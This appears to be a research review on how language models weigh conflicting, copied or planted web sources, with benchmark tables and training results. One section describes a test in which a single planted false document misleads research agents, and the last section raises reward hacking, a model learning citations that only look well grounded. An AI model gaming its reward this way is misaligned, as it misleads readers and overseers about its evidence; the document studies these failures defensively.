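CONFLICTS has only five misinformation queries, so Khatri and colleagues made more from 96 queries whose sources agreed. Like most earlier researchers, they altered true text automatically. For each query, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote one result that contained the right answer, replacing that answer with a plausible wrong one. The query's correct label then changed from "no conflict" to "misinformation".

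| Model | Altered queries labelled misinformation (%) | Unaltered queries labelled misinformation (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | 3.1 | not available |
| Jev 1.13 | 66.7 | 17.7 | 0.81 |
| Decider v1.2 | 50.0 | 3.1 | 0.86 |
| d1 Ultra | 41.7 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 24.0 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Elephant-1 (Baseten) | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.78 |
| Classify-1 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 0.66 |

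Jev 1.13 caught the most planted errors, but it and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 49.0 points after false alarms were subtracted. By this measure, eight of the 11 decision models did significantly worse than Gemini, and the other three tied with it.

The decision models' probabilities were more useful than their labels. The AUC in the last column measures how well those probabilities separate altered queries from unaltered ones. Elephant-1 chose the misinformation label for only 11.5% of the altered queries, yet its AUC was 0.78. The planted error raised the probability of misinformation but rarely made it the most likely type. A builder can therefore flag every query whose misinformation probability is above a lower cut-off, which can be chosen using labelled examples.

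A model can mislabel a conflict and still answer correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 28.1% of the altered queries as having no conflict, but it could take the right answer from the other pages. It labelled another 19.8% as some other type of conflict, which is riskier if that type is conflicting opinions.

The test covers only one kind of misinformation, a wrong name or value in a single result. In many of these queries, a model could have found the error just by seeing which result disagreed with the rest. That method fails when most of the results contain the error.

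### Copies look like agreement

Several pages can contain the same error because they come from the same source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and would have missed many copies.

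They also labelled 150 of the matching pairs by cause. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they had licensed the same material. Eight pairs came from a press release, and in one an outlet had republished another's article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages, but removing the boilerplate barely changed the 18.9% figure.

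Ten newspapers that reprint one agency report add nothing to the evidence for it, because all ten repeat any mistake the agency's reporter made. To test whether models account for this, Metales and colleagues asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they reprint one story |
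|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

Copies strongly affected the two smaller models, and the note about reprints made no significant difference to them. The increases for the Gemini models could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, including the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, because if it had counted the three reports as one, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with a single report.

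Schuster and colleagues tested whether models respond to the number of sources or to repeated text. Models usually preferred a record from a government agency to one from a social media user. When two social media accounts each supplied the same record, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, with an average shift of 33.9 points. When a single record named both accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models kept their preference for the agency. Showing one account's record twice moved them by 30.0 points, almost as much as adding a second account, so the models were responding mainly to the repetition. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but in most cases didn't restore their preference for the agency.

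A system can give one source extra weight even when no websites copy one another. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words, divided into records in different ways. Splitting one source's words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10.3 to 32.7 percentage points. Merging the words of four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9.1 to 31.8 points. A retriever that splits a long page and sends the model several parts as separate documents therefore gives that page extra weight.

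### Grouping pages by origin

The best-supported remedy is to group pages by origin before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. Phi4 then accepted 9% of copied false claims, down from at least 57%, and Llama 3.2 accepted 7%, down from at least 56%. Their acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

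Copies are harder to find than to remove. Comparing the text caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second check compares the names, dates and figures in two reports of the same event, and treats the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details are new. This check caught 91% of the articles that the language model phi4 had reworded, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it recognised 17% of the cases in which journalists had worked from a shared source and added their own details, so some pages that pass both checks will still share an origin.

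This makes it risky to accept a claim whenever two groups of pages support it. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, each false claim had ten copies and the detector recognised each copy with a probability of 0.92. The chance of missing at least one copy, which then counts as a second origin, is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

and the rule did accept 57% of the false claims. It also rejected half of the true ones, because half of them had only one source. Requiring three reports, without any grouping, was worse still. It let in every copied false claim and only a quarter of the true ones.

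A model also has to group sources separately for each claim. Two articles may take an unemployment figure from the same statistics office but rely on interviews with different employers for the reasons. They count as one source for the figure and two for the reasons.

### Majorities and prior beliefs

Researchers knew that models tend to follow the majority of their sources before they began to separate copies from independent sources. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA2 7B true and misleading passages in varying proportions, and the model tended to follow whichever kind was more numerous. They also tested eight models, including ChatGPT, for confirmation bias. The models favoured passages that matched their earlier answers from memory, whether those answers were right or wrong.

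*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) later tested models on 1,635 contested yes/no questions, with about nine web documents for each. Four newer models agreed with the majority of the documents on 68% to 73% of the questions. The documents changed only 10% to 22% of the models' answers, so much of this agreement must have existed before the models read anything, rather than resulting from majority rule.

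Naphade found clearer evidence that repetition matters by showing models only documents that opposed their initial answer. Across four models, paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, while distinct documents changed 63% to 68%. But changing an answer took fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). A new document seems to carry more weight than a repeated one, but models still treat the repeated one as new evidence.

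Larger models tended to change their answers less, although size explained less than half of the variation among the ten models in that comparison. A model that resists changing its answers can reject false claims, but it can also reject correct updates. When Metales and colleagues used false claims that contradicted real-world facts, phi4 accepted 24% of them after three copies, compared with 90% of the claims about invented people. However, it accepted only 20% of the claims that the test treated as genuine updates to real-world facts.

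*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopted a source's wrong answer more often when that answer was already plausible to them. A test that swaps the right answer for an arbitrary wrong one can therefore make a system look safer than it is. For a more realistic test, a builder can ask the model each question without documents, collect its wrong answers, and check how the system handles pages that contain them.

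### Six checks for an answer's evidence

A model that follows copies or its own beliefs will often be right, so checking only the final answer hides the problem. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, propose six checks on how an answer uses the pages behind it:

1. Does a main claim cite a document that exists and is relevant?
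2. Do at least two of the cited documents support the claim?
3. Do those documents go back to at least two independent origins?
4. Do the sources conflict, and if so, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. If the sources agree, does the answer claim neither more nor less than they support? If they conflict, does it attribute each position to its source?
6. If they conflict, does the answer weigh the sources' authority, how recent they are and whether they are consistent?

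The evaluation stops at the first failure. When the sources agree, an answer that passes check 5 is finished.

The paper illustrates the checks with four answers that all say "1945". Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and 1945 is correct. A test of the final answer would give all four full marks, but the checks separate them. (The last column applies the checks to the paper's four cases.)

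| Evidence for "1945" | First check failed |
|---|---|
| Cites two pages with independent origins, such as the builder's records and a newspaper report from the day | None, if it claims no more than they support |
| Cites three pages that all go back to one origin | 3 |
| Cites independent pages but ignores a retrieved page with a different year | 4 |
| Cites a page with a different year as if it supported 1945 | 2 or 4, depending on what else it cites |

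A reader who counts citations will wrongly trust the answer with three over the answer with two. The answer in the last row is even more misleading, though a reader who opens the cited page can at least discover the problem.

Zhao and colleagues applied the checks to 256 real answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had already passed the service's own correctness test. Of these, 23 had no valid citation for a main claim, and four lacked a second supporting source. Another 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that traced to one origin, and 32 missed a conflict in the retrieved pages. A different 85 passed every check, and the remaining 27 failed check 5 or 6.

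Missed conflicts are more common than they appear from these totals. Only 144 answers reached check 4, and 32 of those (22%) missed a conflict. Nobody counted the conflicts missed by answers that failed an earlier check. The audit covers a single service, so other assistants may do better or worse.

A good answer can still fail check 3. Zhao and colleagues note that no honest answer can pass it if all the support for a claim comes from one origin. For a bridge's opening date, the builder's records might be enough, and ten articles based on them would add little. Presenting copies as confirmation misleads readers. The answer can avoid this by citing the original and mentioning that the other pages rely on it.

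A source's authority depends on the claim. A company is a good source for its product's release date but a poor one for the product's safety. Models tend to trust any official-sounding name, so a prompt should tell them to consider how the source could know the fact in question.

Someone also has to apply the checks, and models vary widely at this. Without special training, the open models that Zhao and colleagues tested gave the right overall verdict on between 22% and 87% of 1,160 cases. (They also trained a reward model on the six checks, which a later section covers.)

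### One direct answer against many records

A single false page can also badly mislead a model, even if no other page repeats it. *DRNoise* (2026) tested this with research agents, models that run their own searches over many steps before answering. Each of its 100 tasks has one right answer that no document states directly. The agent has to work it out from records, and two separate sets of records lead to it. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine certificate dates with delivery logs to find the answer, Brindle Components.

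The researchers ran every task twice. The second time, they kept all the true records and added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer. The last column shows how many initially right answers changed to the planted wrong answer.

| Model | Right without the false document (%) | Right with it (%) | Right answers replaced by the false one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
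| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

The four models that could do the tasks lost 66 to 88 points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7, but it had gotten few answers right to begin with. GPT-5.4 also lost 48 points in a different agent program, so the drop doesn't come from one program's design.

GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every task, including those it got wrong. But it searched an average of 4.5 times with the false document present, compared with 7.1 without it, and retrieved a complete set of records in only 16 tasks instead of 45. Stopping early wasn't the only cause of its wrong answers, because in two of the three searches that the researchers examined closely, the agent had already retrieved records that refuted the false answer and gave that answer anyway.

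Even false documents with little apparent authority often misled GPT-5.4. The model replaced 54.3% of its right answers when the false claim came from a hedged, anonymous forum post, compared with 84.0% for a trade publication and 82.7% for an official audit report.

The researchers then tried several ways to help GPT-5.4, which gave 12 right answers out of 100 in the comparison run. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised this to 28. Two instructions that were more specific, telling the agent to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. These last two results are probably optimistic, because the researchers knew what the trap was when they wrote the instructions.

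Replacing one set of records with a report that directly stated the true answer raised the score to 63. The main test is unusual because the only page with a ready-made answer is false, while on the web a correct page will often state the answer too. The 66 to 88 points therefore measure how badly agents can fail on hard questions and don't predict how often a false page will mislead an ordinary search.

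GPT-5.4 did best when it was given all the records and didn't have to search. It answered every task correctly, and still got 91 right when the false document was included, so it could mostly weigh the evidence once it had it. A builder can help an agent gather that evidence by having it list the facts the answer depends on, such as the certificate's expiry date and the three arrival dates, and find a record for each before it accepts anyone's summary.

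## Why models differ and what instructions change

Some models handle a disagreement better than others, even when given the same question and pages. Prompt wording can matter more than the choice of model. Cattan and colleagues measured both effects by running six model settings with four prompts on CONFLICTS. The table shows adherence across all conflict types. Its second column shows how often each model classified the conflict correctly when that was its only task.

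| Model | Right type chosen (%) | Plain prompt (%) | Predicts the type first (%) | Reads all five definitions (%) | Gets the gold type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9 | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.1 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.5 | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
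| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | not reported | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |

### What each prompt isolates

The plain prompt shows a model's default behaviour, because the model has to notice any conflict and decide what to do about it.

In the two-step condition, where the model predicts the type first, the average gain over the plain prompt is 9.0 points. This gain measures how much the model's own classification helps, with its mistakes included.

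The prompt with all five definitions describes how the sources relate but not how to answer, so the model has to work out the right style itself. The average gain is 6.8 points in the table but 5.5 in the paper's text.

Giving the model the gold type in the prompt removes every classification mistake, so the remaining failures come from the writing. This prompt brought average adherence to 88.7%, about 24 points above the plain prompt and 15 above the two-step condition. The 15-point gap is roughly how much misclassification lowers adherence.

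None of the prompts did much to help models find the right answer. Average answer recall stayed between 89.2% and 89.6% in all four conditions, and average grounding between 93.6% and 94.6%.

### Is recognising the conflict the main difference?

With the plain prompt, adherence ranges from 59.4% to 68.3%. When the prompt includes the gold conflict type, the range is only 87.6% to 90.6%, and Qwen 2.5 72B moves from fourth place to first. All six settings can apparently produce the right kind of answer, so much of the difference between them seems to come from whether they recognise the conflict and how they answer by default.

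The narrower range is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores near 100% have less room to differ. The relative gap did not shrink, since the worst setting failed 1.28 times as often as the best with the plain prompt (40.6% against 31.7%) and 1.32 times as often with the gold type (12.4% against 9.4%). But with 458 queries, a score near 89% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the remaining differences could all be due to chance.

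Recognition seems to be only part of the explanation, because models that classify better do only somewhat better with the plain prompt. Across the five models with a classification score, the correlation between the second and third columns is 0.48, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It rises to 0.83 when the models predict the type first and so have to use their classification. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but individual cases also fit this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified slightly better than GPT-4o, yet its plain-prompt adherence was five points lower.

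Gemma and Qwen classified about equally well, but predicting the type first raised Gemma's adherence by 12.2 points and Qwen's by only 3.3. One reason may be that Qwen follows wrong labels more literally. Suppose each model does as well on the queries it labels correctly as it does when given the gold type. For Qwen, those queries contribute 0.531 × 90.6 = 48.1 of its 67.5 points. The other 19.4 points must come from the 46.9% of queries it mislabelled, so about 41% of those answers were good. The same calculation gives 53% for Gemma and 51% to 56% for the other three models. The estimate is crude because the queries a model labels correctly are probably also easier to answer.

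The experiment can't separate recognition from default style, because the gold type could help with both. Describing the type as "conflicting opinions" reveals that the sources disagree and also hints that the user wants to hear about the debate. A model that noticed the debate but habitually gives one answer could therefore improve as much as a model that missed it. To separate the two effects, researchers could tell models how to respond to every type without revealing which type applies.

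Detecting a conflict doesn't seem to be enough for a model to resolve it. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues could detect most conflicts from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, yet the model still relied too heavily on the first source. When the model read several sources together, its activations leaned towards those that the first source produced alone, so the researchers added a fixed correction towards the average for all the sources. This raised accuracy on conflicts caused by facts changing over time from 19.5% to 38.7%. The correction contained no information about the type of conflict, so part of the original failure must have come from how the model combined its sources.

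### Evidence on training, reasoning and size

Khatri and colleagues could not explain why models differed in their tests, because providers don't disclose model sizes or training data. Comparisons between versions of one model are more informative.

One likely influence is preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer. They often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models with this training used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while versions without it did the opposite. It also found that human raters marked down hedges but did not favor expressions of certainty. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all the reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than uncertain ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed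 uncertainty.

This kind of training favours one direct answer, so it should help when the sources agree and hurt when they hold opposing views. It would help explain why models reduce opposing views to one answer, but not why the same models also hedge when their sources agree.

On political topics, training seems to have the opposite effect. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained as an assistant, gave neutral answers with several perspectives on all 84 prompts, which were unfinished sentences without any sources. A model may have learned to be balanced about subjects it recognises as political without applying that habit to a question about fasting and diabetes. People's ratings could teach either habit. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues cited one-sidedness in 49% of their explanations for strongly disliking a model's default answer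 on a divisive issue, but some objected to false balance instead.

Training as an assistant also affects how readily a model follows claims in its input. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tested models from before and after this training with false text that contradicted what they had learned. The trained versions were less likely to follow a short, unsupported statement, but when the false claim came in a coherent passage, both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time. Retrieved pages look more like the coherent passages, so the added resistance may be of little use in a search system, though the experiment didn't test conflicts between sources.

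The cleanest test of reasoning in CONFLICTS compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off. Thinking raised adherence by 1.3 to 3.7 points across the four prompts, but each gain is small enough to be chance. Thinking didn't improve the model's classification in the rerun by Khatri and colleagues, so any benefit probably comes from writing the answer better.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave the model 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions. On 65 questions, the thinking version gave more right answers than the non-thinking version. The researchers attributed 38.4% of these cases to the non-thinking version's failure to compare or reconcile conflicting documents, and 27.7% to its failure to pick out the most relevant one. They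 analysed only questions where thinking helped, so these figures don't measure how often thinking fixes such mistakes. Reasoning doesn't always help. DeepSeek-R1 reported fewer conflicts in NatConfQA than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning first.

Larger models are better at finding a single right answer, but they don't reliably treat sources more evenly. Yang and colleagues scored how unequally the sources contributed to a summary, from 0 if they contributed equally to 100 if one source contributed everything.

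| Model | Accuracy, conflicts over time (%) | Inequality, opposing perspectives | Inequality, different levels of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 36.9 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7 | 32.4 | 30.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.2 | 34.5 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 33.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 29.8 | 20.2 |

Accuracy on temporal conflicts more than triples from the top row to the bottom, while inequality between opposing perspectives falls by only a fifth. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B but slightly less even-handed. On sources with different levels of detail, gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse than the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

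Two other studies suggest that a model's size is a poor guide to its behavior. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested 19 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were not consistently better at resisting users who pushed against the evidence. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), fairly small models learned to present several viewpoints when trained to do so. What developers reward in training may therefore matter as much as size.

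### The best prompt depends on the model

Gemma 3 27B did best when the prompt gave all five definitions, scoring 76.2% compared with 71.6% when it predicted the type first. GPT-4o and all three Gemini settings scored 3.0 to 5.9 points higher when they predicted the type first. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores on the two prompts differed by less than a point.

The choice of prompt can reverse a ranking of models. Gemma had the lowest adherence with the plain prompt, but with the five definitions it came within half a point of the best result from any setting without the gold type. A builder who compares models with one shared prompt may therefore reject a model that only needed a different prompt. Gemma's answer recall also fell from 89.0% to 86.0% with the definitions, a loss of about seven answers out of 228 that the adherence score did not reflect.

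Cattan and colleagues didn't test why the models respond differently. A separate classification step may help a model that tends to settle on an answer before comparing the sources. But if that step picks the wrong type of disagreement, the second step receives the error as fact, whereas a model that classifies and answers in one response could still qualify its own label. Whatever the reason for the difference, a builder has to try both prompts each time the model changes. The one-step prompt needs only one model call, so it is the better choice when the scores are close.

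### The gain from predicted types in 2026

Khatri and colleagues repeated the two-step test in October 2026. They kept Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model that wrote the answers and varied where the conflict type came from. Two judges scored every answer.

| Source of the type | Types right (%) | Adherence, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge (%) | Adherence, Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | – | 87.9 | 91.1 |
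| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0 | 92.1 | 90.6 |
| Decision-1 | 58.1 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Classify-1 | 50.0 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| Gold labels | 100 | 95.3 | 96.8 |

Types predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised adherence by 3.7 points in the first judge's scores and lowered it by 1.5 points in the second's, though the drop could be chance. The original study found a gain of 9.4 points for the same model.

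The judges in these tests differ in strictness, so it helps to compare the share of failures that each kind of type removed. Gold types, which are the true ones, removed 65% of the failures in the original study, 61% under the first judge of the rerun and 64% under the second. Predicted types, which are a model's guesses, removed 27% in the original study and 31% under the first judge, but none under the second. Knowing the true type therefore helps, but the benefit of a predicted type is still uncertain.

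More accurate guesses didn't help much either. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its labels improved the answers by at most one point. Decision-1 classified worse than both and led to answers that were about as good. This may be partly because some wrong labels still lead to the right kind of answer. But Classify-1 was right only half the time, and its labels led to answers no better than those from the plain prompt. For a system like this one, a few more points of overall accuracy make little difference to the answers.

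### Telling a model which claims are disputed

Feedback about a particular answer is more specific than a conflict type. Liu and colleagues tested such feedback on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Four models answered each question with ten Google results in their input. Each model then applied ConflictScore to its own answer, received a report of any claims on which the documents disagreed, and answered again. For comparison, the models also answered once with a prompt that encouraged them to pay attention to the evidence. The last two columns count only questions where ConflictScore had found a conflict.

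| Model | Search results only (%) | Told to attend to the evidence (%) | With conflict feedback (%) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

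All four models improved, by 1.0 to 4.1 points over search results alone and by 0.8 to 2.2 points over the evidence prompt. The feedback evidently helped them identify which answers to reconsider, since they switched on 57% of their wrong answers and only 3% of their right ones. Switching at random would also have corrected some mistakes, because there were only two options, but it would have changed right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

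At these rates, corrections outnumber new errors if more than about 5% of the flagged answers were wrong to begin with. In this test, 19% were. The threshold is about 9% for GPT-4.1 mini, which corrected fewer mistakes and changed more right answers to wrong ones.

The test has no condition in which models answered a second time without feedback, so part of the gain may come from having another try. It also measures which option a model picks, not how it describes a disagreement. The result therefore supports using conflict feedback to catch wrong answers to factual questions, but it doesn't show that the feedback would improve summaries of contested questions.

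### When an instruction about conflict pays for itself

The two prompts that make a model reason about conflict types improve answers to contested questions but make answers somewhat worse when sources agree. Whether they improve a system overall depends on how often each kind of question comes up. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, giving the model all five definitions lowered adherence by 7.4 points on queries without a conflict and raised it by 33.6 points on queries with conflicting opinions. Having it predict the type first lowered adherence by 3.7 points on the first group and raised it by 37.1 points on the second.

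Consider a service that receives only these two kinds of query, and let *p* be the share with conflicting opinions. With the five definitions, the overall change in adherence is

33.6 × *p* − 7.4 × (1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* = 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 33.6) = 0.18, so the prompt helps overall only if more than about 18% of the queries are contested. For predicting the type first, the threshold is 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 37.1), or about 9%.

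| Contested share of the two kinds | Change with all five definitions (points) | Change when predicting the type first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5.4 | −1.7 |
| 10% | −3.3 | +0.4 |
| 20% | +0.8 | +4.5 |
| 42% (as in CONFLICTS) | +9.7 | +13.3 |

Both prompts look like clear improvements because of the benchmark's mix of questions. A service that mostly answers questions about opening hours and release dates could adopt either prompt based on the published averages and end up giving worse answers.

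These thresholds are approximate because the losses come from only a few answers. The calculation also leaves out complementary information, where the five definitions lowered the score by another 5.2 points and predicting the type first made no difference. The threshold for the definitions would therefore be higher if many questions were ambiguous.

The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad. If hiding a real dispute does twice as much harm as a needless hedge, the gain counts double and the threshold for the five definitions falls to 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 67.2), or about 10%. If a needless hedge does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to about 31%. A medical service and a film guide could therefore reasonably choose different prompts for the same model, even if they received the same share of contested questions.

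## Training models and building systems that handle disagreement

When a better prompt isn't enough, a builder can train the model on examples of good answers or add steps around it that compare the documents. Both take more work than rewording a prompt, and each fixes only some of the failures described so far.

### Training a model to judge documents before it answers

Mishra and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning in a fixed format, called a trace, before the answer:

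1. For each document, the model writes whether it supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant. It adds the key fact and a rough rating of the source based on its web address.
2. The model names one of the five conflict types for the whole set.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or declines with a fixed sentence saying that the evidence is insufficient.

The 943 training and validation examples come from CONFLICTS, from an earlier dataset on refusals called Trust-Align, and from questions left over when the team built its test set. The model should decline to answer in 294 of them. Since the training data includes CONFLICTS, that benchmark isn't a fair test of these models. The separate test set has 736 questions, including 128 that the model should decline to answer.

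The team trained Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with QLoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested each model before and after training, using prompts of 1,965, 195 and 40 words. The shortest prompt doesn't mention traces, conflict types or citations.

Training had its biggest effect on when the models declined to answer. Across all models and prompts, the F1 score for declining was at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 afterwards. With the 40-word prompt, for example, Llama declined one of the 128 questions it should have declined before training. After training, it declined 127 of them, along with 17 of the 608 it could have answered. Its precision was 127 ÷ 144, or 0.88, and its recall was 0.99, which gives an F1 of 0.93. When the prompt included worked examples of reasoning instead, the three smaller models declined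 between 32 and 85 of the 128 without training.

These scores may be somewhat too high. All 128 of these test questions came from Trust-Align, which also supplied refusal examples for training, and they keep that dataset's style of web address. A model could have learned to recognise them partly by their appearance. There is some evidence that the trained models learned more than that, because when they wrongly declined an answerable question, its documents usually gave less support than those of the questions they answered.

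Adherence changed less. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, but the largest gain with the longest or shortest prompt was 0.133, and adherence fell by 0.031 for one model. The judges' adherence ratings agree only moderately with people's, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

Recall of the correct answer rose in only seven of the 12 combinations. It rose for all four models with the longest prompt but fell for three with the shortest. Needless refusals explain part of the decline because they count as misses. With the shortest prompt, Mistral declined 49 answerable questions after training, which could account for much of its 0.073 drop in recall.

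### How much the trace itself adds

Training on good answers alone, without the trace, is a cheaper alternative. Mishra and colleagues tried it with two of the models. These are the scores with the 40-word prompt:

| Model and training | F1 for declining | Adherence | Grounding | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.015 | 0.743 | 0.074 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers only | 0.796 | 0.721 | 0.718 | 0.696 |
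| Llama 3.1 8B, trace and answers | 0.934 | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.031 | 0.737 | 0.031 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, answers only | 0.743 | 0.732 | 0.683 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trace and answers | 0.881 | 0.768 | 0.837 | 0.686 |

Training on answers alone produced about 85% of the gain in declining for both models. Adding the trace mainly reduced needless refusals, raising the precision of declining from 0.70 to 0.88 for Llama and from 0.67 to 0.86 for Qwen. The trace may also matter for adherence, which answer-only training didn't improve.

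The grounding measure counts only cited claims, and the short prompt has no instruction to cite, so the untrained models' very low scores with that prompt don't mean that they invented nearly everything. The two longer prompts include that instruction, and with them, grounding scores before and after training were too close to tell apart in six of eight comparisons.

The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the trace. The models trained with it saw 27 or 48 extra examples, and they practised judging documents and naming conflict types as separate exercises. Some of the benefit may come from that practice rather than from writing a trace before each answer. Training with traces also increases the compute needed per answer, since it made these two models' outputs about ten times longer than answer-only training did.

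Giving the trained models the gold conflict type raised adherence by only 0.013 on average, far less than it did for the untrained models in CONFLICTS. The two studies used different judges and questions, but the small gain suggests that a better classifier would add little after this training. Giving the trained models correct notes on each document helped more, raising grounding by 0.047. The gold type lowered grounding by 0.238 for the untrained models in this study, so a small model may not use the label well.

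### Rewarding answers for their evidence

Training on examples shows a model what a good answer looks like. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues used the six cross-source checks described earlier as the score. An answer's label is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes every check that applies, and the reward is

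reward = (label − 1) ÷ 6

An answer without a valid citation gets 0. One that cites several copies of a single source fails the third check and gets 2/6, or 0.33. An answer with label 7 gets 1.

Using a large model to grade every answer during training would be too expensive, so the team trained a small one, Qwen3 4B, as the reward model. Real answers seldom reach the later checks, which left the reward model too few examples to learn from, so the team rewrote answers and added documents to create cases for every outcome. After training on these cases, the reward model gave the right label for 83.9% of the 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3%.

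They then used it to train Qwen3 8B. The question and documents stayed fixed while Qwen wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward model scored them. For each of 512 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled one answer from before training and one from after 200 training steps. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

| Label | Where the answer stopped | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
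| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Several sources with one origin | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Missed a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Overstated or understated the evidence, or didn't attribute the positions | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Weighed conflicting sources badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Passed | 25 | 50 |

Much of the improvement came from learning to cite. The drop in the share of answers without a valid citation would alone have raised the overall mean label to about 3.77, accounting for roughly two thirds of the full gain. Among answers with a valid citation, the mean rose only from 3.88 to 4.32.

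The model showed little sign of getting better at noticing conflicts. Before training, 63 (39%) of the 161 answers that reached the conflict check missed a conflict. After training, 110 (35%) of 316 did, a difference that could be due to chance. More answers passed every check after training, but still fewer than one in ten.

### When a model learns to look well grounded

A model rewarded for its citations could learn to produce citations that only look like good evidence. For instance, it might cite two reprints of one press release as separate confirmations. If the reward model gives such answers high scores, training will reinforce this behavior.

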